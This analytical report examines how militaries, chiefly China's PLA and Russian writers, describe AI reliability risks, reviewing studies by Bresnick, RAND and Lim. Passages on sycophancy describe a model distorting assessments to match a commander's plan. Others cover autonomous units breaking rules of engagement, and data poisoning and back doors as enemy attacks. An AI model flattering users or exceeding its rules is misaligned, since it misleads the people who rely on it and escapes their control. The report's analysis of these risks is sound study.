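# How Militaries Perceive AI Reliability Risks: Evidence from Defence Technical and Doctrinal Writing

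## The writings examined and the failures they describe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in images, steer drones, predict equipment failures, sift intelligence and draft plans. Officers, engineers and officials in China, Russia, the United States, Britain, India, Japan and the NATO alliance have written about how such systems may go wrong. They worry about reliability, which is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. They also worry about robustness, which is how well the system keeps performing when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Their publications are evidence of what they fear, or at least of what they are willing to admit fearing. Those fears may not be accurate, since an engineer may worry about a rare fault and overlook a common one.

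### Who writes, and for whom

Some of the most detailed accounts appear in professional and engineering journals, where officers at staff colleges, engineers in defence firms and university researchers write for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese articles on obstacles to military AI. Affiliates of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Such authors can gain from describing a weakness, because it gives funders a reason to pay for a solution they propose. Engineers at a university of the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force, discussed the difficulties of military language models in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Four of the same engineers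 presented their own military language model in *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues).

Open criticism of the PLA may also damage a career, according to Bresnick, who therefore counts a recommendation that China develop some technology as an indirect admission that China lacks it. This seems sensible, though some of these recommendations must be merely routine. American officers appear to have more room to criticise. Perry wrote *Trust but Verify*, which examines the trustworthiness of language models, as a serving Air Force lieutenant colonel on a fellowship. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial language models, the defence secretary praised it, but Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) argued that it would make the best users better and the worst ones worse.

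Official military newspapers address the whole force. The best known is *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. According to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), the organisation behind the paper is staffed by serving personnel and civilian employees of the military, who are promoted through the military personnel system. Outside contributors include academics at the PLA's National Defence University, two of whom wrote *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The staff and these contributors have little to gain by embarrassing the institution, yet the paper still publishes warnings about AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests one reason is that defending the commander's authority over the machine also protects the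 standing of the officer corps.

Defence ministries issue directives that bind their own forces and guides that tell engineers how to test a system. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that instructions and manuals set out what the US Department of Defense requires, while guidebooks add detail. When an official admits a weakness in a binding document, someone must then pay to test for it. Test offices may benefit from the same admission. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons that include unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input. One solution it proposes is to involve testers earlier.

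Test reports assess a particular system for commanders, buyers and sometimes legislators. Independent testers earn credit by finding faults, while the programme office and the manufacturer may lose money or time as a result. Buying offices write procurement requests for possible suppliers. An office that asks for software to detect decoys implies that it has none good enough, and it backs that implication with money, which a journal author need not do. The office may also be asking because a rival has bought something similar.

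American securities rules require listed companies to tell investors about material risks in their annual filings, and a firm that has warned of AI errors is better placed if shareholders sue after one. Lawyers therefore draft the warnings broadly, so they seldom show how likely a firm thinks a given error is. Firms also have reason to keep quiet about military work. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and named the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* traced the story to a vague and confusing paper in a Chinese journal, and argued that the paper contained no experiment on Baidu's model and showed no link to the PLA.

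### The main failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system goes wrong. Many of the failure modes below come from how machine learning works: a program adjusts itself to a large number of examples instead of following rules written by developers. The program's later behaviour depends on those examples in ways that are hard to foresee.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Lim cites a warning in *PLA Daily* that a model may direct fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed. Language models have the same problem. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found contributors to the newspaper complaining that ChatGPT can give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data.

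An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered to make a model produce the wrong output. The Department of Defense cites patches and camouflage that do not confuse human vision but defeat a trained image-recognition model. A sentry might recognise a tank, for example, while the software labels it a lorry.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model makes errors. If an opponent slips mislabelled pictures of its missile launchers into the other side's training data long before a battle, the trained model may miss the real launchers. Chinese authors in Bresnick's sample expect such contamination, and some add that larger stores of data are harder to protect.

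Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced an output, and its absence is often called the black-box problem. If software recommends striking a bridge, the commander may be unable to tell whether the recommendation is well founded or right only by chance. Opacity hides errors, though it is not itself an error. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a *PLA Daily* article that favoured leaving final decisions to commanders, which would guard against black-box errors.

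Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The failure lies in how people use the software, which may perform as well as its makers promised. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior American military official says that after about two weeks of fighting, a force is working through its prepared target list and commanders want new targets quickly. An analyst in that position has little time to question the software's output.

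A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an intelligence summary that places an enemy brigade in a town which no source report mentions. *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems*, by Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu, three serving and retired Romanian officers, considers the effects on weapons, surveillance and command. Language models make other mistakes that are just as hard to spot in fluent prose. For example, a well-written plan can put a river crossing on the wrong side of a hill. Military Strategy Magazine cites an experiment at the US Army War College in which staff officers found language models unreliable at computation, reasoning about geography and retaining information over long periods.

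Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* describes a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article about it. The article gives the example of a commander who has already settled on a plan. The model distorts its assessment to fit the plan and leaves out the alternatives, and the commander takes the result as confirmation.

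Some errors arise only when several systems interact, and engineers call the result emergent behaviour. The Department of Defense gives the example of a conversation over a delayed line, where both people start talking at once and then both stop, though neither has done anything wrong. Similarly, drones that each avoid collisions correctly might still get in one another's way. Bresnick reports a Chinese concern that drones need to be tested both alone and as part of their swarm.

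### Accidental failure and enemy action

These failures can be accidental or caused by an enemy, and the name of a failure does not always indicate which. Adversarial examples involve an opponent by definition, but distribution shift can result from snow or from an enemy repainting vehicles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes both concerns in Chinese writing. Some writers fear that an adversary will deceive PLA systems with fake signals, maps and videos. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm narrows what its users look at without any enemy involvement.

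American usage is inconsistent. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing (testing under realistic conditions before fielding), defines data poisoning as a type of attack. Yet the same manual instructs testers to allow for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". Inadvertent poisoning presumably means that a force corrupts its own data through carelessness, which the glossary's definition excludes.

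The distinction matters for measuring reliability. Suppose a target recogniser misreads 2 of every 100 images that testers draw at random from the conditions they expect. Its reliability in those conditions is about 98%. But if an enemy discovers what the misread images have in common and can reproduce it at will, the system may fail nearly every time it matters. The 98% figure, though accurate for the test conditions, would then be useless for predicting how the system performs against that enemy. The remedies also differ. More varied training data helps against snow, but a force that fears a clever opponent must also guard its data and attack its own systems to find weak points.

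The difference between accidents and attacks also matters for diplomacy. A state loses little by helping a rival avoid an accident that might start a war, but it will not want to discuss any work it may be doing to blind that rival's sensors. It is also not always possible to tell afterwards whether a failure was an accident or an attack. Papers in Bresnick's sample argue that a force has more reason to distrust its AI if it cannot know whether an adversary has entered its networks. If one of its drones fires on the wrong ship, the force may mistake its own accident for an attack.

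### Four levels of convergence

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concluded that the dangers *PLA Daily* contributors describe resemble those in American articles. Such agreement between militaries about AI failures, or convergence, has four levels: the militaries may name the same failure, blame the same cause, favour the same remedy, and give the matter the same priority.

In two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, officers write that software for recognising vehicles mistakes buses for missile launchers. Northland's engineers blame training data from a single desert exercise range, and Northland wants to collect pictures from more places. Southland's engineers blame enemy decoys, and Southland wants extra sensors and greater secrecy about how the software works. Northland's generals think the problem is serious enough to postpone fielding the system, while Southland's rank it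 well below radio jamming and field the system at once. If a mediator proposed exchanging data on misidentifications, Northland could use the data, but to Southland the proposal would look like a request for instructions on how to fool its weapons.

Militaries can adopt the same remedy for different reasons. Two might both require a human to approve each strike, one because its software is opaque and the other because only an officer can answer to a court. If the software became easier to explain, the first might drop the rule.

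Even the first level needs care, because the same term can cover different things. The Department of Defense defines automation bias in its guidebook to include underestimating a machine, so an officer who ignores a sound warning shows it as much as one who obeys a bad one. Many other writers use the term only for excessive trust. Differences in meaning are harder to resolve across languages. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), recount 14 rounds of talks since 2019 between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, during which each side published three reports on AI terminology.

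### What open sources leave out

Governments classify much of the most useful evidence. The public can read the American testing manual, which applies even to special-access programmes, but cannot see the test results from those programmes, which are among the most secret. The guidebook carries a security-review number and a statement clearing it for release. Officials who clear such texts will more readily approve a description of a weakness common to all machine learning than one of a fault in a particular missile. This probably makes militaries look more alike than they are, because the weaknesses particular to each one stay secret.

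Censorship also limits what Chinese military sources contain. Lim points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorisation, so the newspaper cannot show what individual officers privately believe. If it doesn't mention a problem, officers may still have noticed it but not been permitted to say so there. Authors also censor themselves, and Bresnick warns that this may become more common as Chinese politics tightens. Conventional political statements take up space that technical detail might have filled. The abstract of Sun (2026), *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the army"), quotes Xi Jinping's instructions on manufacturing and says they apply to military affairs too. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an American security website, complains that recent PLA journals and newspapers are either vague about wartime use or full of jargon.

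There is still a fair case for reading them. The analyst Peter Mattis, whom Erickson quotes in *Observations on PLA Studies*, argues that any military that wants to fight fast, coordinated operations must discuss equipment and tactics professionally, and can do so only in the open. Mattis also warns that the information is not always current or accurate, and that its weight depends on who wrote it and where they work. Those details are sometimes hard to establish. In *China's Army in 2025*, Erickson found that a large body of official reporting on China's ground forces gave no unit designators and very few officers' ranks.

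Published opinion may also have little to do with practice. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of their study and add news reports of actual use to offset it. Lim finds a similar gap in China. A newspaper there insists that human commanders are essential, but procurement records, as other researchers read them, suggest that the leadership hopes AI will make up for weak commanders. The United States shows a gap too. The American manual of December 2024 defines hallucination in its glossary but excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature. About a year later, the Pentagon was offering language models to its staff through GenAI.mil.

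## Reviews of Chinese military journals and the PLA's newspaper

Chinese officers, engineers and academics have published a great deal about military AI, most of it only in Chinese. Three reviews cover large amounts of this writing. Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, read journals and news items from January 2024 to July 2025. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched more than eight years of *PLA Daily* by keyword. All three reviews found authors who worry about the data AI depends on. However, Bresnick and Wang's team disagree about whether Chinese authors fear that AI could start or widen a war.

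### Obstacles described from 2020 to 2022

Bresnick searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of Chinese journals, for articles whose titles or abstracts paired a term for AI with a term for weapons or deterrence. After discarding articles unrelated to military AI, Bresnick read the remaining 130 in full and logged in detail the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. Most of their authors belonged to the PLA, the defence industry or universities outside the PLA, but eight articles give no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links, and one came from researchers at government ministries. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

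More than half of the 130 articles, 71 in total, cover military AI without discussing obstacles to it. Such writing still appears. In the abstract of a 2026 overview, Sun Bailin calls AI one of the pillars of a strong army and mentions no way in which it might fail. The other 59 articles therefore show what concerns the writers who discuss obstacles, but not how common such concern is.

Bresnick sorted the authors' doubts about present-day systems under six headings and gave examples of each.

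| Property in doubt | Examples listed | What some of the authors fear |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Opaque algorithms would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning |
| Predictability | 4 | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
| Controllability | 2 | People may be unable to control AI fully, which could endanger society |
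| Robustness and security | 2 | Adversarial examples can deceive deep neural networks |
| Bias | 1 | Image-recognition algorithms may be biased |

The numbers count the examples Bresnick chose to list, which may not match the number of articles that make each point, so they are only a rough guide to the authors' priorities. The headings also overlap, and the complaint that autonomous weapons depend on neural networks and deep learning, for example, appears under both explainability and predictability. Still, explainability is prominent, partly because some authors expect soldiers to use a system badly, or not at all, if they do not trust it. Distrust could then waste the investment even if the system's advice was sound.

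Engineers in any country might raise these doubts, but the complaints about data are more particular to China, which has not fought a war for over four decades and so has little combat data for training weapons. Exercises supply some, but several authors note that they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in war. Simulations are slow and expensive. Even a war might supply less useful data than expected, because confusion and deliberate deception make it hard to label battlefield data credibly. For example, a picture of a burning vehicle cannot be used to train a model to distinguish tanks from decoys if nobody knows which it was.

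Other complaints concern record-keeping. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy explain that some military data is kept on paper and rarely digitized, which introduces errors and prevents other parts of the force from training their systems on it. Some experts add that the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has.

Many of the proposed remedies are meant for forces with few training examples. One is transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a model trained on one problem to a similar one. Another is to combine data with knowledge graphs, which record facts and the relations between them in machine-usable form. Some authors also propose bringing in commercial data firms. Most of these remedies would help less with false examples than with a shortage of examples.

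The authors complain that developers work in what one article calls "scattered and chaotic conditions". Companies are building unmanned boats and submarines, for instance, without robust common standards, so one maker's drone may be unable to use data from another maker's sensor. Some authors cite the United States, which they say delayed expanding its unmanned forces while it tried to make the existing ones work together.

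The authors also conclude that an autonomous weapon cannot be fully evaluated, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet. They complain that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacks standards for testing. More fundamentally, some say they do not know how to measure a system's intelligence, and they see little reason to trust a system whose intelligence nobody can verify.

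Bresnick found more in these articles about how to build a testing regime than about what is wrong with the present one, and attributes this to Chinese experts having only recently turned to the subject. The proposals include standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment. Some authors want everyone involved, from device makers to end users, to test their own part rigorously before anyone connects the parts. These proposals show that the authors think testing is inadequate, but they don't identify which systems have failed a test or how serious the failures were.

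Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA or that their complaints are accurate. Many work outside the PLA, and even those inside it may not know about its most advanced systems. But Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose, because they are writing for other Chinese specialists. This seems right about outright invention but is less convincing about exaggeration, given the authors' interest in funding.

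### Concerns in 2024 and 2025

RAND published its review in March 2026. Wang and colleagues chose 16 journals by a snowball search, in which each relevant publication leads to others. They also looked through publications by the intelligence science faculty at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and searched *PLA Daily* and the state broadcaster by keyword. In total, they reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items. Many of the journals do not offer full texts online, so the team sometimes worked from abstracts or summaries. They illustrate each concern with a few articles and do not count how many others raise it.

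Engineers again name scarce data as a leading complaint, and they now describe the problem separately for different environments. Under water, sensors are limited and few datasets exist. In the air, engineers lack real examples of complex combat. They propose to collect more data, standardise measurements across systems, and supplement real data with synthetic data from simulations. Synthetic data can fill the gap only to the extent that the simulations match real combat. Other engineers are working on algorithms that can learn from small samples or correct for sensor interference.

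Chinese military writers also worry about the people who use AI. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must ask it suitable questions, understand its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. The PLA already used the term "five incapables" for five things its officers often struggle to do, including making independent operational decisions and managing unexpected situations. With AI, these officers must also judge a machine's advice. Some writers propose standard courses, a library of example cases and incentives to attract talent. Others would change the software to adapt its options to the user and the stage of the decision.

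Bresnick saw complaints about the workforce in the earlier articles but left them out of the analysis, which covered only technology, standards and testing. Poor AI literacy is therefore missing from Bresnick's findings even though it may have been a worry before 2022, and comparing the two reviews cannot show whether the concern has grown.

Several authors in the RAND sample fear back doors, hidden ways into a system that an enemy could use. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable different PLA systems are, and others work on detecting malicious code. Two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University worry instead that an enemy might attack the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on, which could stop a system even if its software had passed every test.

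Wang and colleagues report that many PLA researchers also worry about hallucination, and that some are looking for ways to reduce it. Chinese scholars expect AI to make errors unlike human ones, which users may overlook because they are hard to imagine. For example, an officer might check the arithmetic in a supply plan but not whether the depot it names exists.

Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could hardly have covered hallucination. By June 2026 *PLA Daily* was warning about sycophancy. According to Liu, the newspaper's article attributes the problem to the way developers train models and to human feedback loops. It says sycophancy is far more dangerous in war than in daily life, and that it will make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely as generative AI enters intelligence assessment and wargaming. *PLA Daily* usually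 favours having a human make the final decision, but this does little against sycophancy, because the model errs by agreeing with that human.

Wang and colleagues also looked for work on "politically reliable" AI but found no journal articles or reports devoted to it. Civilian departments have regulated AI-generated content, and some of their rules penalise output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest the PLA may take political reliability for granted in any system it uses.

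Much of this writing is about machines that the PLA may not yet have put to serious use. The team found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or to make several unmanned systems work together. Chinese warnings about combat AI are therefore probably mostly forecasts. They may be right, but they are based on how the technology works, on foreign wars and on exercises.

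### Whether Chinese authors fear escalation

Most of the scholars Bresnick cites believe that AI and related technologies could make war more likely or harder to contain. They expect more pre-emptive strikes, more arms races and more difficulty controlling escalation. Some fear that cyber or autonomous weapons might attack nuclear forces or their command systems. Others think a commander who relies too heavily on AI could escalate a conflict by accident.

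Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found relatively little on escalation, and little on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability or AI that acts outside human control. They call these omissions potential blind spots. A diplomat who read only the RAND review might think Chinese officers have hardly considered how AI could start a war, while one who read only Bresnick might expect them to share that worry already.

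Some of the difference surely comes from how each study chose its articles. Bresnick lists seven pairs of search terms, and six of them combine AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". Such searches will naturally favour authors who worry about strategic stability. The other pair, "weapon" and "artificial intelligence", is not inherently about escalation. (The Chinese printed for "nuclear weapons" is the word for deterrence. If this is more than a misprint, Bresnick ran the deterrence search twice, though the "weapon" search probably caught many of the missing articles because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon".) It is unclear how far the search terms skewed the sample, because Bresnick does not say how many articles each pair returned, and the "weapon" search may have supplied most of them.

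By contrast, nearly all of the 16 journals in the RAND sample deal with engineering or computing, judging by their titles. They include *Acta Automatica Sinica*, *Control Theory and Applications*, *Communication Countermeasures* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. They don't include any of the seven journals that Bresnick lists as the most frequent sources of the 59 articles, or *Foreign Affairs Review*, where PLA-affiliated authors in Bresnick's sample discussed a cyberattack on American drones. An engineer writing about how to steer several drones at once has little reason to discuss how wars begin, even if the question worries them. Reading abstracts makes such concerns even harder to find, because an engineer who does mention escalation may do so in a single paragraph near the end.

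Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell why PLA researchers write so little on these topics. They suggest that the researchers may lack interest, may not appreciate the risks, or may discuss them only in classified or internal journals. The PLA may also think that civilian specialists are already dealing with them. The team does not mention here that its choice of journals could be a reason, but it does elsewhere in the review. It found little about AI in military medicine or search and rescue, and notes that such articles might appear mainly in journals it did not survey. That caveat seems to apply at least as well to escalation.

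The idea that civilians cover the subject has some support. Wang and colleagues know of Chinese experts outside the military who discuss it, and at least 12 of the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed are by academics outside the PLA. Bresnick does not break the concerns down by affiliation, so it is unclear whether those academics raised most of the concerns about escalation.

The dates of the samples may also explain some of the difference. More than a year separates them, and an author who saw military AI as a distant prospect in 2021 may have been freer to speculate about its dangers than one whose institute was building it in 2025. The samples also come from different journals, so nobody can separate the effect of time from the effect of journal using the published results. Repeating Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025 would be a simple way to separate them.

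Sampling does not fully explain the absence of discussion about escalation, since the RAND team also searched *PLA Daily*, which is not an engineering journal. If officers were free to discuss escalation there, the search should have found some examples. But the team notes that Chinese news media may leave out weaknesses and sensitive issues that are inconvenient to the Communist Party. An article on how China's own AI might cause an unwanted war would be an obvious candidate for omission.

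Military sources do write about such dangers when the AI is American. Wang and colleagues quote Shi Haiming, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, and two co-authors, who warn that a "hegemonic country" will have less to deter it from intervening abroad once it deploys autonomous weapons widely. Shi and his co-authors also expect such weapons to start an arms race. When Google relaxed its restrictions on military uses of its AI, one of the PLA's official social media accounts accused the United States of risking opening Pandora's box.

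The defence ministry has made the same argument. In March 2026, when asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Jiang Bin objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions about war and to letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. The headline of the published answer calls for keeping humans in charge and preventing a loss of control. This is good evidence that the ministry finds the argument useful against a rival, but weak evidence that anyone there fears losing control of a Chinese system.

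At least one recent warning is about command in general and names no foreign country. In *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* ("Mastering intelligence while embracing it"), published in *PLA Daily* in December 2026, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan warn that combat units acting on their own without firm rules may pursue destruction so single-mindedly that they break the rules of engagement, or even cross what Sun and Li call the red lines of war and political bottom lines. These units can use AI to find and strike targets for themselves, though some may include people. Sun and Li want commanders to keep control over main actions, key points and thresholds. The article never uses the word "escalation", so a keyword search would miss it, but crossing a political red line in wartime is close to what others mean by the term.

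The RAND review shows that one part of the Chinese literature seldom discusses escalation, but it does not establish that the PLA as a whole overlooks it. Bresnick's sample shows that some Chinese defence experts worry about escalation, although the search terms probably make the worry look more common than it is.

### The commander's final authority

Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Communist Party control of the army. A program then searched the full text of each for combinations of Chinese words and phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, for example with the phrase "the commander decides". Lim notes that this method measures how often the newspaper uses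 certain framings and does not replace a close reading of each article.

The number of articles affirming the commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. A fair comparison has to allow for the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, since the number of articles that mentioned AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period.

| *PLA Daily* articles counted by Lim | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
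|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| The same, as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |
| Linking AI to data quality or training data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |
| The same, as a share of AI articles | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.3 times |

If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 affirmations of the commander's authority in 2025. Growth in coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, leaving roughly a third of the rise. Even this remainder is doubtful, because many articles that mention a drone have no reason to discuss command. Articles that link AI to command are a better comparison, and Lim reports that these "roughly tripled". Tripling alone would have turned 45 affirmations into 135, leaving only 18 to explain,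 and because Lim's figure is approximate, growth in these articles could account for much of that too. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. If each year's count is treated as a random draw from what the editors might have printed, the figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the share since 2018 to a rise of about 80%.

Lim's claim that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message therefore stands, but these counts do not support the impression that the newspaper has become much more insistent about it. Attention to data grew much faster, outpacing the growth in AI coverage by a factor of more than three. *PLA Daily* printed another 71 articles on AI and data in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. Data is probably the strongest candidate for a reliability concern that is gaining ground in the newspaper.

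According to Lim, *PLA Daily*'s central argument for keeping commanders in charge is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, however capable the algorithm. This may not be a concern about reliability, because better testing would not change the mind of an officer who accepts the argument.

Some contributors combine this argument with doubts about the technology. Sun and Li hold that machines can help an army do things correctly, but that deciding what is right to do still depends on a commander's experience, intuition and sense of responsibility. They fear that commanders will grow dependent on a system whose plans look nearly perfect, and eventually let it make life-and-death decisions. This is automation bias, though they do not use the term. They describe the human as the last and most important "gate", and say the commander should immediately take back the decision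 if the system's orders conflict with the design of the operation.

Sun and Li also warn that when a network connects headquarters directly to the smallest unit, a senior commander may be tempted to direct that unit personally and lose sight of the wider battle. Software testing would not catch this error, because the network would be working as designed.

Some of this writing may have political motives. Lim found that *PLA Daily* defends human command in operational language more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the ratio, because operational concerns and party control are not separate in China's armed forces.

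### False reports as training data

In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By then five of the six members whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. Lim argues that such purges threaten the reliability of military AI. Officers who have watched superiors disappear have good reason to overstate their units' readiness. If reports of readiness, supplies and personnel are false, the software that draws on them will give commanders bad advice, and commanders may trust that advice more than they would trust the officers.

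The argument applies only to some kinds of AI. Lim notes that systems that track submarines or recognise targets learn mainly from sensors, not from people who might distort their reports to protect their careers. Systems that rely on human reports are the most exposed to such distortion, and they are also the ones that could help a leadership that does not trust its commanders.

Lim counted some 340 articles in *PLA Daily* that link AI to the quality, sampling or management of data. Some warn of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared in the newspaper six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Well over a hundred articles mention both AI and data integrity, but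 Lim found none that connects an officer's political incentive to lie with the data that military AI would depend on.

To make sure, Lim ran several searches pairing terms for false reporting with terms for AI, training data, poisoned data and pressure. The articles that came up dealt with civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation or technical flaws in datasets. But Bresnick treats a recommendation as an indirect admission of weakness. By that rule, an article urging units to collect readiness data automatically might be a tactful way of saying that officers lie, and Lim's keyword searches would probably miss it.

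The article by Sun and Li fits the pattern. They list deepfakes, data contamination and algorithmic deception among the causes of a thicker fog of war, and advise commanders to cross-check intelligence and keep doubting it. Yet they write that AI-enabled networks can ensure that units report the situation at the front accurately and without interruption. They treat a good connection as enough for accurate reporting, and do not consider that a unit with a perfect connection might send a false report.

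Writers in Bresnick's sample make similar complaints. They say that exercise data is poor because no peacetime exercise matches the scale of a war, and that records are inaccurate because they are kept on paper. Staged exercises or invented results would also corrupt the data, and more storage or better sensors would not fix this.

Lim reads the silence in two ways. On the weaker reading, writers see the connection but cannot publish it, because that would mean accusing Xi's own campaign of corrupting the army's information. In that case, nobody could infer from the silence what officers understand. On the stronger reading, the institution has not seen the connection at all. Lim thinks open sources cannot show which reading is right and does not rely on the stronger one.

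The weaker reading seems more likely, because it would be odd if no Chinese officer had connected false reports with bad training data. The step is short, and *PLA Daily* has published both premises many times. Its writers can discuss fraud by civilian statisticians, so they are familiar with the idea that people falsify data. The Central Military Commission is plainly aware of the lying too, since it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025. Analysts outside China readily make the connection. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) pointed to subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders. According to Lim, two other writers had already predicted that the purges would distort what officers report to their superiors.

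Lim regards even the weaker reading as serious, because an army that cannot name a problem in its own press cannot debate it there or circulate a corrective doctrine. This is persuasive about the newspaper, but it does not support Lim's further conclusion that the army cannot address the problem at all. Engineers could compare readiness reports with fuel use or maintenance records and discard any reports that do not match, without publishing an explanation of why officers lie. PLA specialists may also be discussing false reports in the classified and internal journals that Wang and colleagues mention in connection with escalation.

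## Russian military and engineering articles on AI risk

Outsiders have easy access to far fewer Russian articles than Chinese ones on how military AI may fail. The Russian articles are too few for a count like Bresnick and Lim's of Chinese ones, but they show how particular authors reason. Generals and lecturers at military institutions write about command, staff work and the laws of war. Engineers at civilian universities write about autonomous machines in general, cite weapons as the most dangerous example, and take much of their evidence from Western reports.

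### What Burenok would leave to a machine

The most senior of these authors is Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He used to head a defence ministry institute that studies how Russia should develop and buy weapons. In April 2021 he published an article on AI in future wars in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the journal of the Russian General Staff. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews the article for the NATO Defense College and quotes it at length.

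Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost any automated system AI. Burenok says an automated system follows algorithms that its designers wrote for situations they foresaw, while AI can make decisions with incomplete information in a changing situation and improve its own software as it operates.

Burenok thinks designers can write algorithms for a weapon fairly easily because its task is narrow. Commanding forces is much harder to automate, because in combat "similar situations do not repeat themselves" and nobody can prepare an algorithm for each one. For the time being, automation can only prepare the information a commander uses to decide. *PLA Daily* also argues that the commander should decide, but mainly because a machine cannot bear responsibility. Burenok's reason here is technical, and it would no longer hold if machines became good at handling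 unfamiliar situations.

Burenok nevertheless expects AI to spread through most military work, from predicting accidents at bases to planning the delivery of spare parts. The article lists five unsolved problems, which Burenok thinks Russia shares with other countries:

- collecting and organising knowledge about political and military threats;
- modelling how people reason in combat;
- holding a dialogue in ordinary language, including informal orders given when lives are at risk;
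- planning operations from a constant flow of reconnaissance, weather and terrain data;
- training systems while they are in use.

Language models have made great progress on dialogue since then. All five are things that engineers had yet to build, not ways a finished system might go wrong. The article's clearest warning comes at the end, where Burenok calls it "a very risky path" to let any system, however perfect, plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms.

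This is in tension with the definition of AI at the start. Burenok thinks the ability to learn and adapt separates AI from automation, but also fears that ability. It makes testing harder too, because a system that rewrites itself in the field may soon behave differently from the version that was tested. Burenok asks designers to be responsible but, in the passages Fink quotes, does not say how they could limit what a system learns.

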